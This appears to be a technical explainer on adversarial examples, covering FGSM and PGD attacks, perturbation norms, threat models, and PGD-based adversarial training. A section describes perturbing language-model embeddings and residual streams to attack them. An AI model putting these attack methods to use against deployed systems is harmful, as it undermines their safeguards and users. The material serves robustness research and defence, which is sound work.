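# Adversarial Attacks on Learned Representations, and Training Against Them

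## What are adversarial examples and learned representations?

An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered to make a machine-learning model get it wrong. The alteration is usually tiny. A photograph of a school bus and its altered copy can look identical to a person, while an image classifier labels the first "school bus" and the second "ostrich". Researchers have known about this weakness in neural networks since 2013 but have not removed it. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) note in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* that networks are still far less robust than human vision.

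The same kind of tampering works inside a network. A network computes a series of intermediate vectors, called its learned representations, between the input and the answer. Anyone with full access to the model can alter one of these vectors without changing the input. Both kinds of attack rely on a few ideas developed in research on image classifiers.

### Classifiers, losses and gradients

A classifier is a function that takes an input and returns a score for each of a fixed set of classes. Its prediction is the class with the highest score. Much of the research uses CIFAR-10, a collection of colour images in ten classes such as cat, truck and airplane. Each image is 32 by 32 pixels, with a red, a green and a blue value for each pixel, so the classifier receives a list of 3,072 numbers, usually scaled to between 0 and 1. An image is then a point in a 3,072-dimensional space, and a change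 to the image, called a perturbation and usually written δ, is a short arrow from that point to another.

The loss measures how wrong the classifier is on one labelled example. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) writes it as L(θ, x, y), where θ is the network's adjustable parameters, x is the input and y is the correct label. The loss is usually cross-entropy, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class. It is about 0.1 when that probability is 0.9 and about 4.6 when it is 0.01. Training computes the gradient of the loss with respect to θ (how fast the loss changes as each parameter changes) and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the loss.

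An attacker holds θ fixed and takes the gradient with respect to the input instead. For a CIFAR-10 image this gradient, written ∇ₓL, is a list of 3,072 slopes, one for each colour value. For a small perturbation,

L(θ, x + δ, y) ≈ L(θ, x, y) + δ · ∇ₓL(θ, x, y).

The attacker increases the loss by raising the input values whose slopes are positive and lowering those whose slopes are negative. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) points out that backpropagation, the procedure that computes the training gradient, can also compute these slopes efficiently. The paper's fast gradient sign method (FGSM) uses them to take a single step, and projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many.

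### The discovery

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) found and named adversarial examples in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They looked for the smallest perturbation to an image that would make a network output a wrong label of their choosing. They solved this problem approximately with L-BFGS, a general-purpose optimisation routine, and the perturbations they found were very small. In the paper's best-known illustration, a photo classifier labels a whole row of altered pictures as ostriches, though a reader can't see what has changed in any of them.

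Whether a small change to an input fools these networks depends on the direction of the change, and random sampling almost never finds a harmful direction. Szegedy and colleagues added random noise to images of handwritten digits until the digits were hardly readable, and the network still classified about half of them correctly. With adversarial changes, which were far smaller, it classified none correctly. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) points out that if a system fails on one random input in a billion, a million random tests have less than a 0.1% chance of catching a failure, while a deliberate search may find one immediately.

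The other surprise was that an image altered to fool one network often also fooled another that had a different architecture or was trained on different images. Researchers call this transfer.

Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017), working in computer security, had developed much the same method in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, first presented in 2013. They attacked detectors of malicious PDF files. Their algorithm starts from a malicious file, steps down the gradient of the detector's suspicion score, and projects the result back whenever it is more than a set distance from the original. (Attacks on linear spam filters are older. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, dates them to 2004 in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, and dates the earliest precursor of this research to 1988.) The altered PDF didn't need to look unchanged, but it had to keep working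 as malware, so the attacker could add content but not remove any. The limits on acceptable changes depend on the application, and for images researchers settled on one that is easy to write down.

### How small is small?

That limit is a budget, ε, on the size of δ. A perturbation succeeds if the network's prediction on x + δ differs from the correct label and the size of δ is at most ε. "Size" needs a definition, and two are standard:

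- The l-infinity norm, ‖δ‖∞ = maxᵢ |δᵢ|, is the largest change to any single number.
- The l2 norm, ‖δ‖₂ = √(Σᵢ δᵢ²), is the ordinary Euclidean length.

The perturbations within a budget ε form a ball in the mathematical sense, though only the l2 ball is round. The l-infinity ball is a cube with sides of length 2ε.

Goodfellow and colleagues gave a reason for using the cube. Digital images often store each value in 8 bits, which discards anything finer than 1/255 of the range, so a classifier should not react to a perturbation whose every entry is smaller than that. Researchers have since allowed larger perturbations. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) describes a public leaderboard that, on CIFAR-10, allows perturbations of up to 8/255 under the l-infinity norm and up to 0.5 under the l2 norm. Both limits are meant to be small enough that no allowed perturbation changes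 an image's true label.

Those two numbers look as if one could compare them directly, and one can't. Some arithmetic shows how differently they constrain an attacker on a 3,072-value image:

| | l-infinity, ε = 8/255 | l2, ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Largest change to one value | 8 steps (0.031) | about 128 steps (0.5) |
| Change to each value if all move equally | 8 steps | 2.3 steps |
| Values that can move by 8 steps at once | all 3,072 | 254 |
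| Greatest Euclidean length | 1.74 | 0.5 |

The 1.74 is the distance from the centre of the cube to a corner, (8/255) × √3,072. An attacker limited to the cube can change every colour value by the maximum at once and end up more than three times as far away as the l2 budget permits. An attacker limited to the l2 ball can change a single value by half the scale, which falls outside the cube, so neither ball contains the other. The cube's volume is larger by a factor of roughly 10⁶⁹⁶, though volume in thousands of dimensions is a poor guide to how much harm an attacker can do. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), which compares 186 robust models with ordinary ones, treats the l2 budget of 0.5 as the weaker threat and finds that models trained to withstand it lose less of their ordinary accuracy.

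The gap between the norms also widens with the number of dimensions. A common input size for ImageNet, a larger photo collection, is 150,528 numbers. Croce and colleagues halve the l-infinity budget there to 4/255, yet the corners of the smaller cube are still about 6.1 from its centre in l2 distance. A budget is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the norm and the number of dimensions.

Real attackers can make changes that are not small in norm, such as rotating a picture or putting a sticker on a road sign. Carlini and colleagues concede that the small-norm setting is highly limited, but defend it because a model that fails there will almost certainly fail under more realistic attacks. Resisting small-norm attacks does not imply that a model will resist realistic ones.

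### Threat models and scores

The norm and the budget are part of a threat model, which states what a defence should withstand. Carlini and colleagues divide a threat model into the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, and argue that without a threat model, a claim of robustness is either impossible or trivial to refute. The attacker may want any wrong answer (an untargeted attack) or a particular one, such as "ostrich" (a targeted attack). The budget, ε, limits the attacker's capabilities.

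The attacker's knowledge of the model makes the biggest practical difference. A white-box attacker knows everything about the model, including its parameters, and can therefore compute ∇ₓL exactly. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about the model's internals and can at most send inputs and observe outputs. A grey-box attacker has partial knowledge, such as the architecture but not the parameters. Transfer makes black-box access less of an obstacle than it sounds. NIST describes the usual procedure, in which the attacker trains a substitute model, runs a white-box attack on it, and sends the resulting inputs to the real target.

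Researchers mostly test defences in the white-box setting. Security engineers have long assumed that attackers will learn how a system works (Kerckhoffs' principle, from nineteenth-century cryptography). A model that withstands an attacker with full knowledge will also withstand one with less, but the reverse isn't necessarily true.

Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test images that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it classifies correctly under every perturbation within the budget. Salvatore and colleagues report both for a WideResNet-28-10, a common image network, trained in the ordinary way on CIFAR-10. Its clean accuracy is 94.78%, but its robust accuracy at an l-infinity budget of 8/255 is 0%, which means that every test image it classifies correctly has a nearby version that it gets wrong.

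A score of zero is easy to trust because each failure comes with an example that anybody can check. Higher scores are harder to interpret because nobody can try every point in a 3,072-dimensional cube. Croce and colleagues note that computing the exact score is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer. Experimenters instead run an attack and count the images on which it fails. Those images may be safe, or the attack may have missed a perturbation that would make the network misclassify them. The published score is therefore an upper bound on the true one, and a weak attack makes it too high.

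### Inside the network

A neural network is a chain of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers from the layer before and computes a new list, and the numbers in these lists are the network's activations. Cut the chain after any layer, call everything before the cut f and everything after it g, and the whole network is

g(f(x)).

The vector f(x) is the network's representation of x at that layer, also called features or latents. The representation is learned because training sets the parameters of f, and no engineer decides what any number in the vector should stand for.

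One could treat f(x) as a single vector or as a set of separate detectors, such as one for wheels and one for fur. The 2013 paper on adversarial examples opens with this question. Szegedy and colleagues, who write a layer's activations as φ(x), collected the images that most strongly excite a single unit and compared them with the images that lie furthest along a random direction in activation space. Both sets looked about equally coherent. They concluded that the space as a whole, rather than its individual units, contains the meaning, which is some reason to let an attack move through that space in any direction.

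When the network is split into f and g, the two kinds of attack differ only in where they add δ. An input attack adds it to the input x, which gives g(f(x + δ)). A representation attack leaves x unchanged and adds δ to the activations f(x), which gives g(f(x) + δ). In the first case δ has as many entries as the input, and in the second as many as the layer has activations.

The gradient that the second attack needs is a by-product of the first. Write h for f(x). By the chain rule,

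∇ₓL = J_f(x)ᵀ ∇ₕL,

where J_f(x) is the table of slopes of every activation with respect to every input value. Backpropagation works from the output towards the input, so it has already computed ∇ₕL by the time it arrives at ∇ₓL.

Goodfellow and colleagues observed that computer-vision researchers often used Euclidean distance between representations to approximate how different two images look to a person. Adversarial examples make this approximation unreliable, because two images that people can't tell apart may have representations belonging to different classes.

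### Text, embeddings and the residual stream

Everything so far assumes that an attacker can make tiny changes to the input, which isn't possible with text. A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and there is no token one per cent of the way from "cat" to "dog". The gradient may point in a promising direction, but the attacker can only replace one token with another, which may also change the meaning of the sentence.

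The attacker therefore has to search over combinations of tokens. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴ ways to fill a 20-token string at the end of a prompt. *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (2024) argues that such searches require too much computation to run during training, and moves the attack from the tokens to their embeddings.

That step is the embedding, a language model's first operation, which looks up a vector for each token. These vectors are lists of real numbers, so an attacker can shift them as gradually as the colour values of an image. The paper places a small ball around the embedding of each token in the prompt and allows any perturbation that stays inside it. In the notation above, f is just the lookup table.

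The perturbed vectors generally no longer correspond to any text. One can replace each with the embedding of the nearest real token, but *One Token Embedding Is Enough to Deadlock Your Large Reasoning Model* (2025) reports that this rounding often moves the vectors so far that the attack stops working. An attack on embeddings therefore requires access to the model's internals, so someone typing into a chat window cannot carry it out.

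Attackers can also perturb a model's internal representations directly. Most language models are transformers, and *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes a transformer's layers as all reading from and writing to one shared vector per token, the residual stream. Each layer adds its output to the stream, so at any depth the stream is the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all the layers so far. It has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. A perturbation added to the stream at one layer reaches every later layer unless one of them cancels it.

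The choice of norm matters here in a way that it doesn't for pixels, because the axes of the residual stream are arbitrary. A pixel's red value is a real quantity with its own scale. In contrast, Elhage and colleagues note that one could rotate the entire residual stream, along with every matrix that reads from or writes to it, without changing the model's behavior. Rotation preserves the l2 length of a perturbation but can change its largest coordinate. An l2 budget therefore permits the same perturbations whichever axes one picks, while the perturbations permitted by an l-infinity budget depend on the axes.

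## How does projected gradient descent search for the worst perturbation?

An attacker with full access to a classifier tries to solve one optimisation problem for each input:

maximise L(θ, x + δ, y) over every δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

The attacker chooses only δ, which for a CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers. A neural network's loss has many separate peaks as a function of those numbers, so an attacker who climbs to the top of one can't be sure it is the highest in the ball.

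Projected gradient descent (PGD) increases the loss in short steps and returns to the ball whenever a step leaves it. It is called descent because optimisation usually means minimising, and increasing the loss is the same as decreasing its negative. Each step treats the loss as linear, which is nearly true over a short enough distance, so most of the method comes from the linear case.

### The best step for a linear loss

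If the loss is exactly linear, adding δ changes it by δ · g, where g is the gradient ∇ₓL. The perturbation that increases the loss most then has a simple formula in each norm.

Under the l-infinity norm, the attacker can set each entry of δ separately, anywhere from −ε to ε. The change in the loss is a sum of terms δᵢgᵢ, and each term is largest when δᵢ has size ε and the same sign as gᵢ. The best perturbation is therefore

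δ = ε · sign(g),

and it raises the loss by ε‖g‖₁, where ‖g‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the slopes. This is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) of Goodfellow and colleagues. FGSM ignores how steep each slope is. A pixel value with a slope of 0.001 moves exactly as far as one with a slope of 10.

Under the l2 norm, all the entries draw on one shared budget. The product δ · g equals ‖δ‖₂‖g‖₂ times the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, so the attacker does best by pointing δ along the gradient and using the full length:

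δ = ε · g/‖g‖₂.

The loss then rises by ε‖g‖₂, and values with steeper slopes move further. *Mind the Box* (Croce and Hein, 2021) gives both formulas as solutions of the same problem, and adds the case where the budget limits the sum of the absolute changes (the l1 norm). The best step then uses the whole budget on the single value with the steepest slope.

A two-input classifier shows the difference. Its score is 3x₁ − 4x₂ plus a constant, and it picks the correct class whenever the score is positive. At some input the score is 0.6, and an attacker with a budget of ε = 0.1 wants to push it below zero.

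With the l-infinity budget, the attacker subtracts 0.1 from x₁ and adds 0.1 to x₂. The score falls by 0.1 × (3 + 4) = 0.7, to −0.1, and the decision flips. With the l2 budget, the attacker moves in the direction opposite the weight vector (3, −4), which has length 5, so δ = (−0.06, 0.08). The score falls by 0.18 + 0.32 = 0.5, to 0.1, which is not enough to flip the decision. Flipping it would take an l2 budget of just over 0.12.

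Most of that difference arises because a budget of 0.1 allows longer perturbations in the l-infinity norm than in the l2 norm. The successful perturbation, (−0.1, 0.1), has a Euclidean length of 0.141. An l2 attacker with a budget of 0.141 could shift the score by 0.707, slightly more than the l-infinity attacker did.

With thousands of inputs, the shifts become much larger. Suppose a linear score depends on all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, and every weight has the same size, m. An l-infinity attacker with the usual budget of 8/255 can shift the score by about 96m, and an l2 attacker with a budget of 0.5 can shift it by about 28m. Moving every value by 8/255 in a random direction typically shifts the score by only about 1.7m, because most of the effects cancel. Goodfellow and colleagues' explanation of adversarial examples centres on the fact that the total effect on the score grows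 in proportion to the number of dimensions, while the largest change to any one value stays the same.

They also tested FGSM on logistic regression, where it finds the exact worst perturbation. The model's score is linear in the input, so FGSM finds the perturbation that lowers the correct class's score the most. The loss is not linear, but it rises whenever that score falls, so the same perturbation also raises the loss the most. Their model distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s with an error rate of 1.6%. FGSM with ε = 0.25, on pixels running from 0 to 1, raised the error rate to 99%.

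### When the loss curves

For a deep network the linear formula is only an approximation, and it gets worse with distance. A one-dimensional example is enough to show how it can fail. Let a perturbation δ raise the loss by

δ − 10δ²,

and let the budget be ε = 0.1. The slope is 1 − 20δ, which is 1 at the starting point. FGSM reads off the positive sign and jumps the full distance, to δ = 0.1, where the gain is 0.1 − 0.1 = 0. It has jumped clean over the peak and landed at the same height on the other side.

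PGD with a step size of 0.025 recomputes the slope after each step. The first step reaches 0.025, where the slope is 0.5, still positive. The second reaches 0.05, where the slope is zero, so PGD stops. The gain there is 0.05 − 0.025 = 0.025, the highest possible.

FGSM would have worked well with a smaller budget. If ε is 0.03, the best allowed point is δ = 0.03, and FGSM reaches it in one step. PGD takes two steps, moving first to 0.025 and then to 0.05, which the projection brings back to 0.03. The advantage of taking many steps depends on how much the loss curves within the ball.

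In real networks, the loss is often far from linear within the ball. Mądry and colleagues attacked a normally trained wide CIFAR-10 network with a budget of 8/255. Its accuracy fell from 95.2% on clean images to 32.7% under FGSM and 3.5% under 20 steps of PGD. When they trained the same architecture on FGSM examples, it scored 95.1% against FGSM but 0.0% against PGD. A model can therefore resist FGSM's single step while other points in the ball still fool it.

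*Adversarial examples in the physical world* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) reports a similar result for an ImageNet classifier. FGSM halved the classifier's accuracy with a budget of 2/255, but larger budgets did little more damage until about 32/255. An attack that made good use of the larger budgets would have kept lowering accuracy. Accuracy dropped towards zero beyond 32/255, but by then the noise also made the images unrecognizable to people.

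### The algorithm

Kurakin and colleagues proposed the obvious repair, which was to apply FGSM repeatedly with a small step and clip the result each time. They called this the basic iterative method. Carlini and colleagues describe it as nearly identical to PGD apart from the random start. The full procedure is:

1. Set δ to a random point in the ball (or to zero).
2. Compute the gradient g of the loss at the current point, x + δ.
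3. Take a step of size α. For l-infinity, add α · sign(g) to δ. For l2, add α · g/‖g‖₂.
4. If δ has left the ball, project it back.
5. Repeat from step 2 for a fixed number of steps.

Projecting means replacing δ with the nearest point that the budget allows. For l-infinity, the attacker clips δ, setting any entry above ε to ε and any entry below −ε to −ε. For l2, if ‖δ‖₂ is greater than ε, the attacker multiplies δ by ε/‖δ‖₂, which shortens it to length ε and keeps its direction. For example, if δ = (0.12, −0.05) and ε = 0.1, clipping gives (0.1, −0.05). The l2 length of δ is 0.13, so rescaling gives roughly (0.092, −0.038).

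For images, x + δ must also be a valid picture, with every value between 0 and 1. Under an l-infinity budget, the attacker can meet both constraints in one step by clipping each value to whichever limit is tighter. Under other norms, projecting onto the ball and then clipping to the valid range gives an allowed point, but not always the nearest one. Croce and Hein proved that under the l1 norm this shortcut can leave part of the budget unused and keep the attack from reaching part of the allowed region. They expect the problem to be worst for l1, where the usual budget is 12, and milder for the much smaller l2 and l-infinity budgets.

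The projection also depends only on the shape of the ball, so it can undo some of the increase in loss from the step just taken, as *Constrained Gradient Descent* (2021) points out. In practice most attackers accept this weakness, because both projections are one line of code. The tutorial *From adversarial examples to training robust models* implements the whole l-infinity attack in fewer than twenty lines of Python. Its code also shows that FGSM is PGD with a zero start, one step, and α = ε.

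Using the sign of the gradient in step 3 is optimal for a linear loss, and it also makes the step size α easier to choose. Raw gradients can differ in size by orders of magnitude between images, and between the start and end of one attack. With the sign, every coordinate whose slope isn't zero moves by exactly α, so one can choose α based on ε alone. Mądry and colleagues give this as their reason for using the sign. Dividing the gradient by its length has the same benefit for l2.

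### Step size, steps and restarts

Whoever runs the attack has to choose α and the number of steps together. The steps must add up to enough distance to reach the useful parts of the ball. These are four published choices (MNIST is a collection of small images of handwritten digits):

| Source and data | Budget ε | Step α | Steps | Furthest a value can travel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurakin and colleagues, ImageNet | 8/255 | 1/255 | 10 | 10/255 |
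| Mądry and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 2/255 | 7 | 14/255 |
| Mądry and colleagues, MNIST | 0.3 | 0.01 | 40 | 0.4 |
| Bartoldson and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 2/255 | 10 | 20/255 |

All four settings can move a value from the centre of the cube to any of its faces. Only the last, from Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, can also move a value across the full width of 16/255, which matters if a random start puts it near the wrong face. They used these settings to attack images during training and took 40 steps for testing.

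A fixed step size can make PGD jump back and forth across a peak without ever settling on it. In the curved example, where the peak is at 0.05, using α = 0.03 instead of 0.025 moves PGD to 0.03, then to 0.06, where the slope is negative, then back to 0.03, and so on. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found much the same behaviour in attacks on real networks. The loss levelled off after a few steps unless α was extremely small, and an extremely small α didn't produce better results either. They concluded that the number of steps is a misleading measure of an attack's strength.

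The Auto-PGD variant starts with a large step of 2ε and checks its progress at preset iterations. If fewer than three quarters of the steps since the last check raised the loss, or if the best loss so far has stopped improving, it halves the step and resumes from the best point it has found. On the curved example, halving the step of 0.03 and resuming from 0.06 leads to 0.045, and further halvings bring the search closer to 0.05. Auto-PGD also adds momentum, which carries part of each move into the next.

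Across 43 models built to resist l-infinity attacks, the version of ordinary PGD that did best on average used momentum and a step size of ε/4, the ratio Mądry and colleagues had already chosen for CIFAR-10. It left 54.84% of test images correctly classified. Auto-PGD was slightly stronger, leaving 54.00%.

Starting at a random point a short distance from x helps the attack avoid flat spots in the loss. According to *From adversarial examples to training robust models*, a network trained to resist an attack that always starts at x can develop a loss that is almost flat exactly at the training images but steep right beside them. Carlini and colleagues cite work in which random starts also reduced the size of the perturbation an attacker needs by 10%.

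An attacker can also run the procedure several times from different random points and keep the best result. An image then counts as correct only if the model classifies it correctly after every run, so restarts can lower measured accuracy but not raise it. Carlini and colleagues cite evidence that at least ten starts are effective. The size of the effect varies. In *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* (2019), increasing the attack to 100 steps lowered the accuracy of an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model from 57.4% to 57.2%. An outside evaluator, Marius Mosbach, then combined 100 steps with 1,000 restarts and lowered it to 52.9%. He used only 1,000 test images, which gives a standard error of about 1.6 points, so the drop is probably not sampling noise, though its size is uncertain.

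Mądry and colleagues found something similar with their MNIST model. Going from 40 steps to 100 lowered its accuracy from 93.2% to 91.8%, while staying at 40 steps and using 20 starts lowered it to 90.4%. But PGD needs one forward and one backward pass through the network per step, so 20 starts of 40 steps take eight times as much computation as one start of 100.

### Aiming at a particular class

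So far the attack has been untargeted. A targeted attack replaces the correct label y with the target t and steps down the loss instead of up:

δ ← project(δ − α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x + δ, t))).

A low loss on the label t means the network gives t a high probability, so the targeted attack moves the image towards t, whereas the untargeted attack only moves it away from y.

Kurakin and colleagues introduced this targeted variant because ImageNet has many nearly identical classes, and an untargeted attack often just changed the label from one breed of sled dog to another. Their target was the class to which the network assigned the lowest probability for the original image. Although this goal is harder, the attack made the network misclassify most images even at fairly small perturbation budgets.

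Carlini and colleagues note that attacking each wrong class in turn sometimes succeeds where one untargeted attack fails. In principle a targeted attack can't be easier than an untargeted one, since reaching the target class t also counts as a wrong answer, but the two searches maximize different functions and so get stuck at different points. With ten classes, running all the targeted attacks takes nine times as much computation.

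### A hundred thousand starts

Since PGD finds only a local peak, its result depends on where it starts. If some peaks were far higher than others, a handful of restarts would be weak evidence about the worst case. To investigate this, Mądry and colleagues (2017) took five images each from the MNIST and CIFAR-10 test sets, started PGD from 100,000 random points in the l-infinity ball around each image, and ran it until the loss stopped rising. They did this on networks trained normally and on networks trained to resist PGD.

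The final losses for each image clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. They also clustered on the networks trained to resist the attack, where they were much lower.

The runs reached separate peaks rather than the same one. The distances between their end points were close to the expected distance between two random points in the ball, which is about 1.42 in Euclidean length for CIFAR-10 at 8/255. The angles between the perturbations were close to 90 degrees, as they are for unrelated directions in a high-dimensional space. Along a straight line from one end point to another, the loss dipped in the middle but stayed well above the loss at a random point.

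Some of the perturbations pointed partly against the gradient at the original image x. FGSM could not have found them, because they lower the loss under the linear approximation at x.

### The "first-order adversary" conjecture

From these results, Mądry and colleagues conjectured that no first-order attack, meaning one that uses only the values and gradients of the loss, will find perturbations with significantly higher loss than PGD does. A network that withstands PGD would then withstand all first-order attacks. They compared this to cryptography, where a cipher counts as secure if no attacker with a realistic amount of computing time can break it, except that here the limit is on the attacker's method. They thought this limit was reasonable because almost everyone in machine learning optimises with gradients.

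If this is true, one properly run attack could stand in for a whole class of attacks, including ones nobody has invented yet.

The experiment doesn't prove that PGD finds the worst perturbation. Ten images and a few networks are a small sample, and Mądry and colleagues acknowledge that isolated peaks with much higher loss could exist. A random start leads to a given peak only if it lands in that peak's basin, the set of points from which PGD climbs to it. If 100,000 starts all miss a basin, then with 95% confidence it fills less than about 0.003% of the ball. But the ball is a cube in 3,072 dimensions, and a smaller cube with sides 99% as long takes up only about 4 × 10⁻¹⁴ of its volume. 100,000 random starts could therefore all miss a basin that is nearly as wide as the ball in every direction. Whether trained networks have such basins is an empirical question that random sampling is poorly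 suited to settle.

All 100,000 runs also used the same update rule and the same loss, and a different first-order attack might change either one. Changing how the step size evolves makes little difference, judging by the 0.84 points that Auto-PGD gained, which fits the conjecture quite well. Changing the loss matters more. When Auto-PGD used a loss that compares the scores of the leading classes, average accuracy under Auto-PGD on the same 43 models fell from 54.00% to 48.53%, though the attack still used only gradients. The conjecture may therefore hold for the height of the peaks in the cross-entropy loss but fail as a guarantee that PGD finds every error a gradient attack can find.

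### High loss is not the same as an error

The choice of loss can matter this much because cross-entropy depends only on the probability of the correct class, while the prediction depends on which class has the highest probability. *SDM* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of two perturbed versions of one image, both within 8/255. In the first, the correct class has a probability of 30% and the loss is 1.196, but the other 70% is spread so thinly over nine wrong classes that the network still classifies the image correctly. In the second, the correct class has a probability of 35% and the loss is only 1.057, but a single wrong class has 57%, so the network misclassifies the image. An attacker who looked only for the highest loss would keep the first version, even though only the second fools the network.

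With ten classes, the network must be right if it gives the correct class a probability above one half, which means a loss below 0.69. It must be wrong if that probability is below one tenth, which means a loss above 2.30. Between these two losses, it could be either. PGD often pushes an ordinary network's loss far beyond 2.30, so the distinction between raising the loss and causing an error matters mainly for networks trained to resist attack, whose losses stay low.

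### A lower bound on the worst loss

Even when PGD falls short of the worst case, its output still carries information. It returns an actual perturbation inside the ball, and the worst loss can't be lower than the loss at that point. In symbols,

L(θ, x + δ_PGD, y) ≤ max L(θ, x + δ, y).

PGD therefore gives a lower bound on the worst loss. More steps or restarts can raise that bound but never lower it, provided the attacker keeps the best point found. In the curved example, FGSM's bound on the gain was 0 and PGD's was 0.025, which happened to be exact. In a real network, the attacker can't tell from PGD's output whether the bound is exact or how far off it is.

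Other methods compute an upper bound on the maximum loss. *From adversarial examples to training robust models* describes convex relaxation, which replaces the network with a simpler mathematical object whose possible outputs include everything the real network could produce. The worst loss of that object is easier to compute and is at least as high as the true one. If this upper bound is below 0.69, no perturbation in the ball can make the network misclassify the image, a guarantee that PGD can never give. But the simpler object also allows outputs that no real perturbation could cause, so the bound may be too high to be useful.

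An exact method instead turns the search into an integer program, an optimisation problem in which some of the unknowns must be whole numbers. It finds the true maximum, but according to the tutorial the program has as many variables as the network has hidden units, and solving it is extremely slow.

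## What did the first networks trained against this attack achieve?

The perturbations that PGD finds can also serve as training data. Goodfellow and colleagues had trained networks on FGSM examples in 2014. Mądry and colleagues used PGD instead, and in 2017 reported networks that kept much of their accuracy against strong white-box attacks on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

### The min-max objective

Ordinary training looks for parameters θ that make the average loss on the data small. Adversarial training replaces the loss at each example with the highest loss in the ball around it:

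min_θ E[ max_{‖δ‖ ≤ ε} L(θ, x + δ, y) ],

where E is the average over labelled examples (x, y). The inner maximisation is the attack, and the outer minimisation is the training. Problems of this form go back to the statistician Abraham Wald, who studied them in the 1930s and 1940s.

The objective doesn't depend on any particular attack. If the worst-case loss on an image is low enough, no perturbation within the budget can make the network misclassify it.

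In practice, nobody can compute the inner maximum for a large network, so training uses the loss at the point PGD found, which is only a lower bound on the worst loss. This training loss can fall because the network becomes robust or because it changes so that PGD stops finding the high-loss points, and the two cases look the same in the training loss.

### The training loop

Each update goes as follows:

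1. Draw a batch of labelled images.
2. Hold θ fixed and run PGD from a random starting point in the ball around each image.
3. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to θ at the perturbed images, treating each δ as a constant.
4. Adjust θ slightly to reduce that loss.
5. Throw the perturbations away and go back to step 1.

The attack has to run again for every batch because the parameters have changed and old perturbations may no longer work. Mądry and colleagues used only one random start per image on each pass through the data. They reasoned that restarts would add nothing, since each image gets a new start on every later pass.

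### Danskin's theorem

Step 3 looks suspicious. The worst δ depends on θ, so changing θ may make a different perturbation the worst one, yet the gradient ignores this. Danskin's theorem, a result in optimisation from 1967, gives conditions under which ignoring it is correct. Write g(θ, δ) for the loss on one example and φ(θ) for its maximum over the ball. If the gradient of g with respect to θ exists everywhere and is continuous, and a single perturbation δ* attains the maximum, then

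∇φ(θ) = ∇_θ g(θ, δ*).

For example, let the loss be g(θ, δ) = θδ − δ²/2, with δ between −1 and 1, and let θ = 0.6. The worst perturbation is δ* = 0.6. With δ held at 0.6, the slope of g with respect to θ is 0.6. The maximum over δ is φ(θ) = θ²/2, whose slope at θ = 0.6 is also 0.6. The two slopes agree because g is flat in δ at its peak, so a slight shift in the worst perturbation barely changes the loss.

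Real networks break the theorem's conditions in three places.

Most networks use ReLU units, which output max(0, z) and so have a kink at z = 0, where the slope jumps. Mądry and colleagues thought the kinks were harmless because they occupy zero volume, so training should almost never land on one. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) generalizes the theorem to cover functions with kinks.

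Even the general version requires an exactly optimal δ, and PGD only finds local peaks. If the attack in the example above had returned δ = 0 instead of 0.6, the slope with respect to θ would have been zero, and training would have stalled even though the worst loss could still fall. Mądry and colleagues argued that one can apply the theorem to a smaller region in which PGD's peak is the highest point. The update then lowers the loss at the adversarial example PGD found, but the loss may rise at other peaks in the ball.

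The third problem is ties. Mądry and colleagues had stated as a corollary that stepping against the gradient at any one maximiser lowers the worst loss. Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training*, found a counterexample. It is easy to see how one can arise. Take a model with two parameters and two possible perturbations, whose losses are

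1 + θ₁ + 2θ₂ and 1 + θ₁ − 2θ₂.

At θ = (0, 0) both losses are 1. The attack returns the first perturbation, whose gradient is (1, 2), and a training step of size 0.1 moves θ to (−0.1, −0.2). The first loss falls to 0.5, but the second rises to 1.3, which is now the worst loss. A smaller step also raises the worst loss, which is 1 + 3η after a step of size η. Moving to (−0.1, 0) would have lowered both losses to 0.9, but finding that direction requires both maximisers.

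Exact ties are presumably rare, but near-ties may not be, given how many separate peaks of similar height the 100,000-start experiment found. Latorre and colleagues built a training method that considers several maximisers, and with it robustness on CIFAR-10 rose faster early in training. Ordinary PGD training did better on networks that combine ReLU units with batch normalisation (layers that rescale activations using the statistics of each batch). Latorre and colleagues say current theory can't explain why.

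So the theorem motivates the method but doesn't guarantee that it works. The better evidence is that when Mądry and colleagues ran the loop, the loss on freshly attacked training images fell steadily on both datasets.

### The 2017 results

The MNIST network was small, with two convolutional layers and one fully connected layer of 1,024 units. Mądry and colleagues trained it with ε = 0.3, on pixels running from 0 to 1, and 40 PGD steps of 0.01. For CIFAR-10 they used a wide residual network with ε = 8 on the 0–255 scale and 7 steps of 2. The accuracies were:

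| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.8% | 87.3% |
| FGSM | 95.6% | 56.1% |
| PGD with the training settings | 93.2% | 50.0% |
| Strongest PGD tried | 89.3% (100 steps, 20 restarts) | 45.8% (20 steps) |
| PGD transferred from a separately trained robust copy | 95.7% | 64.2% |
| PGD transferred from a normally trained copy | not reported | 86.0% |

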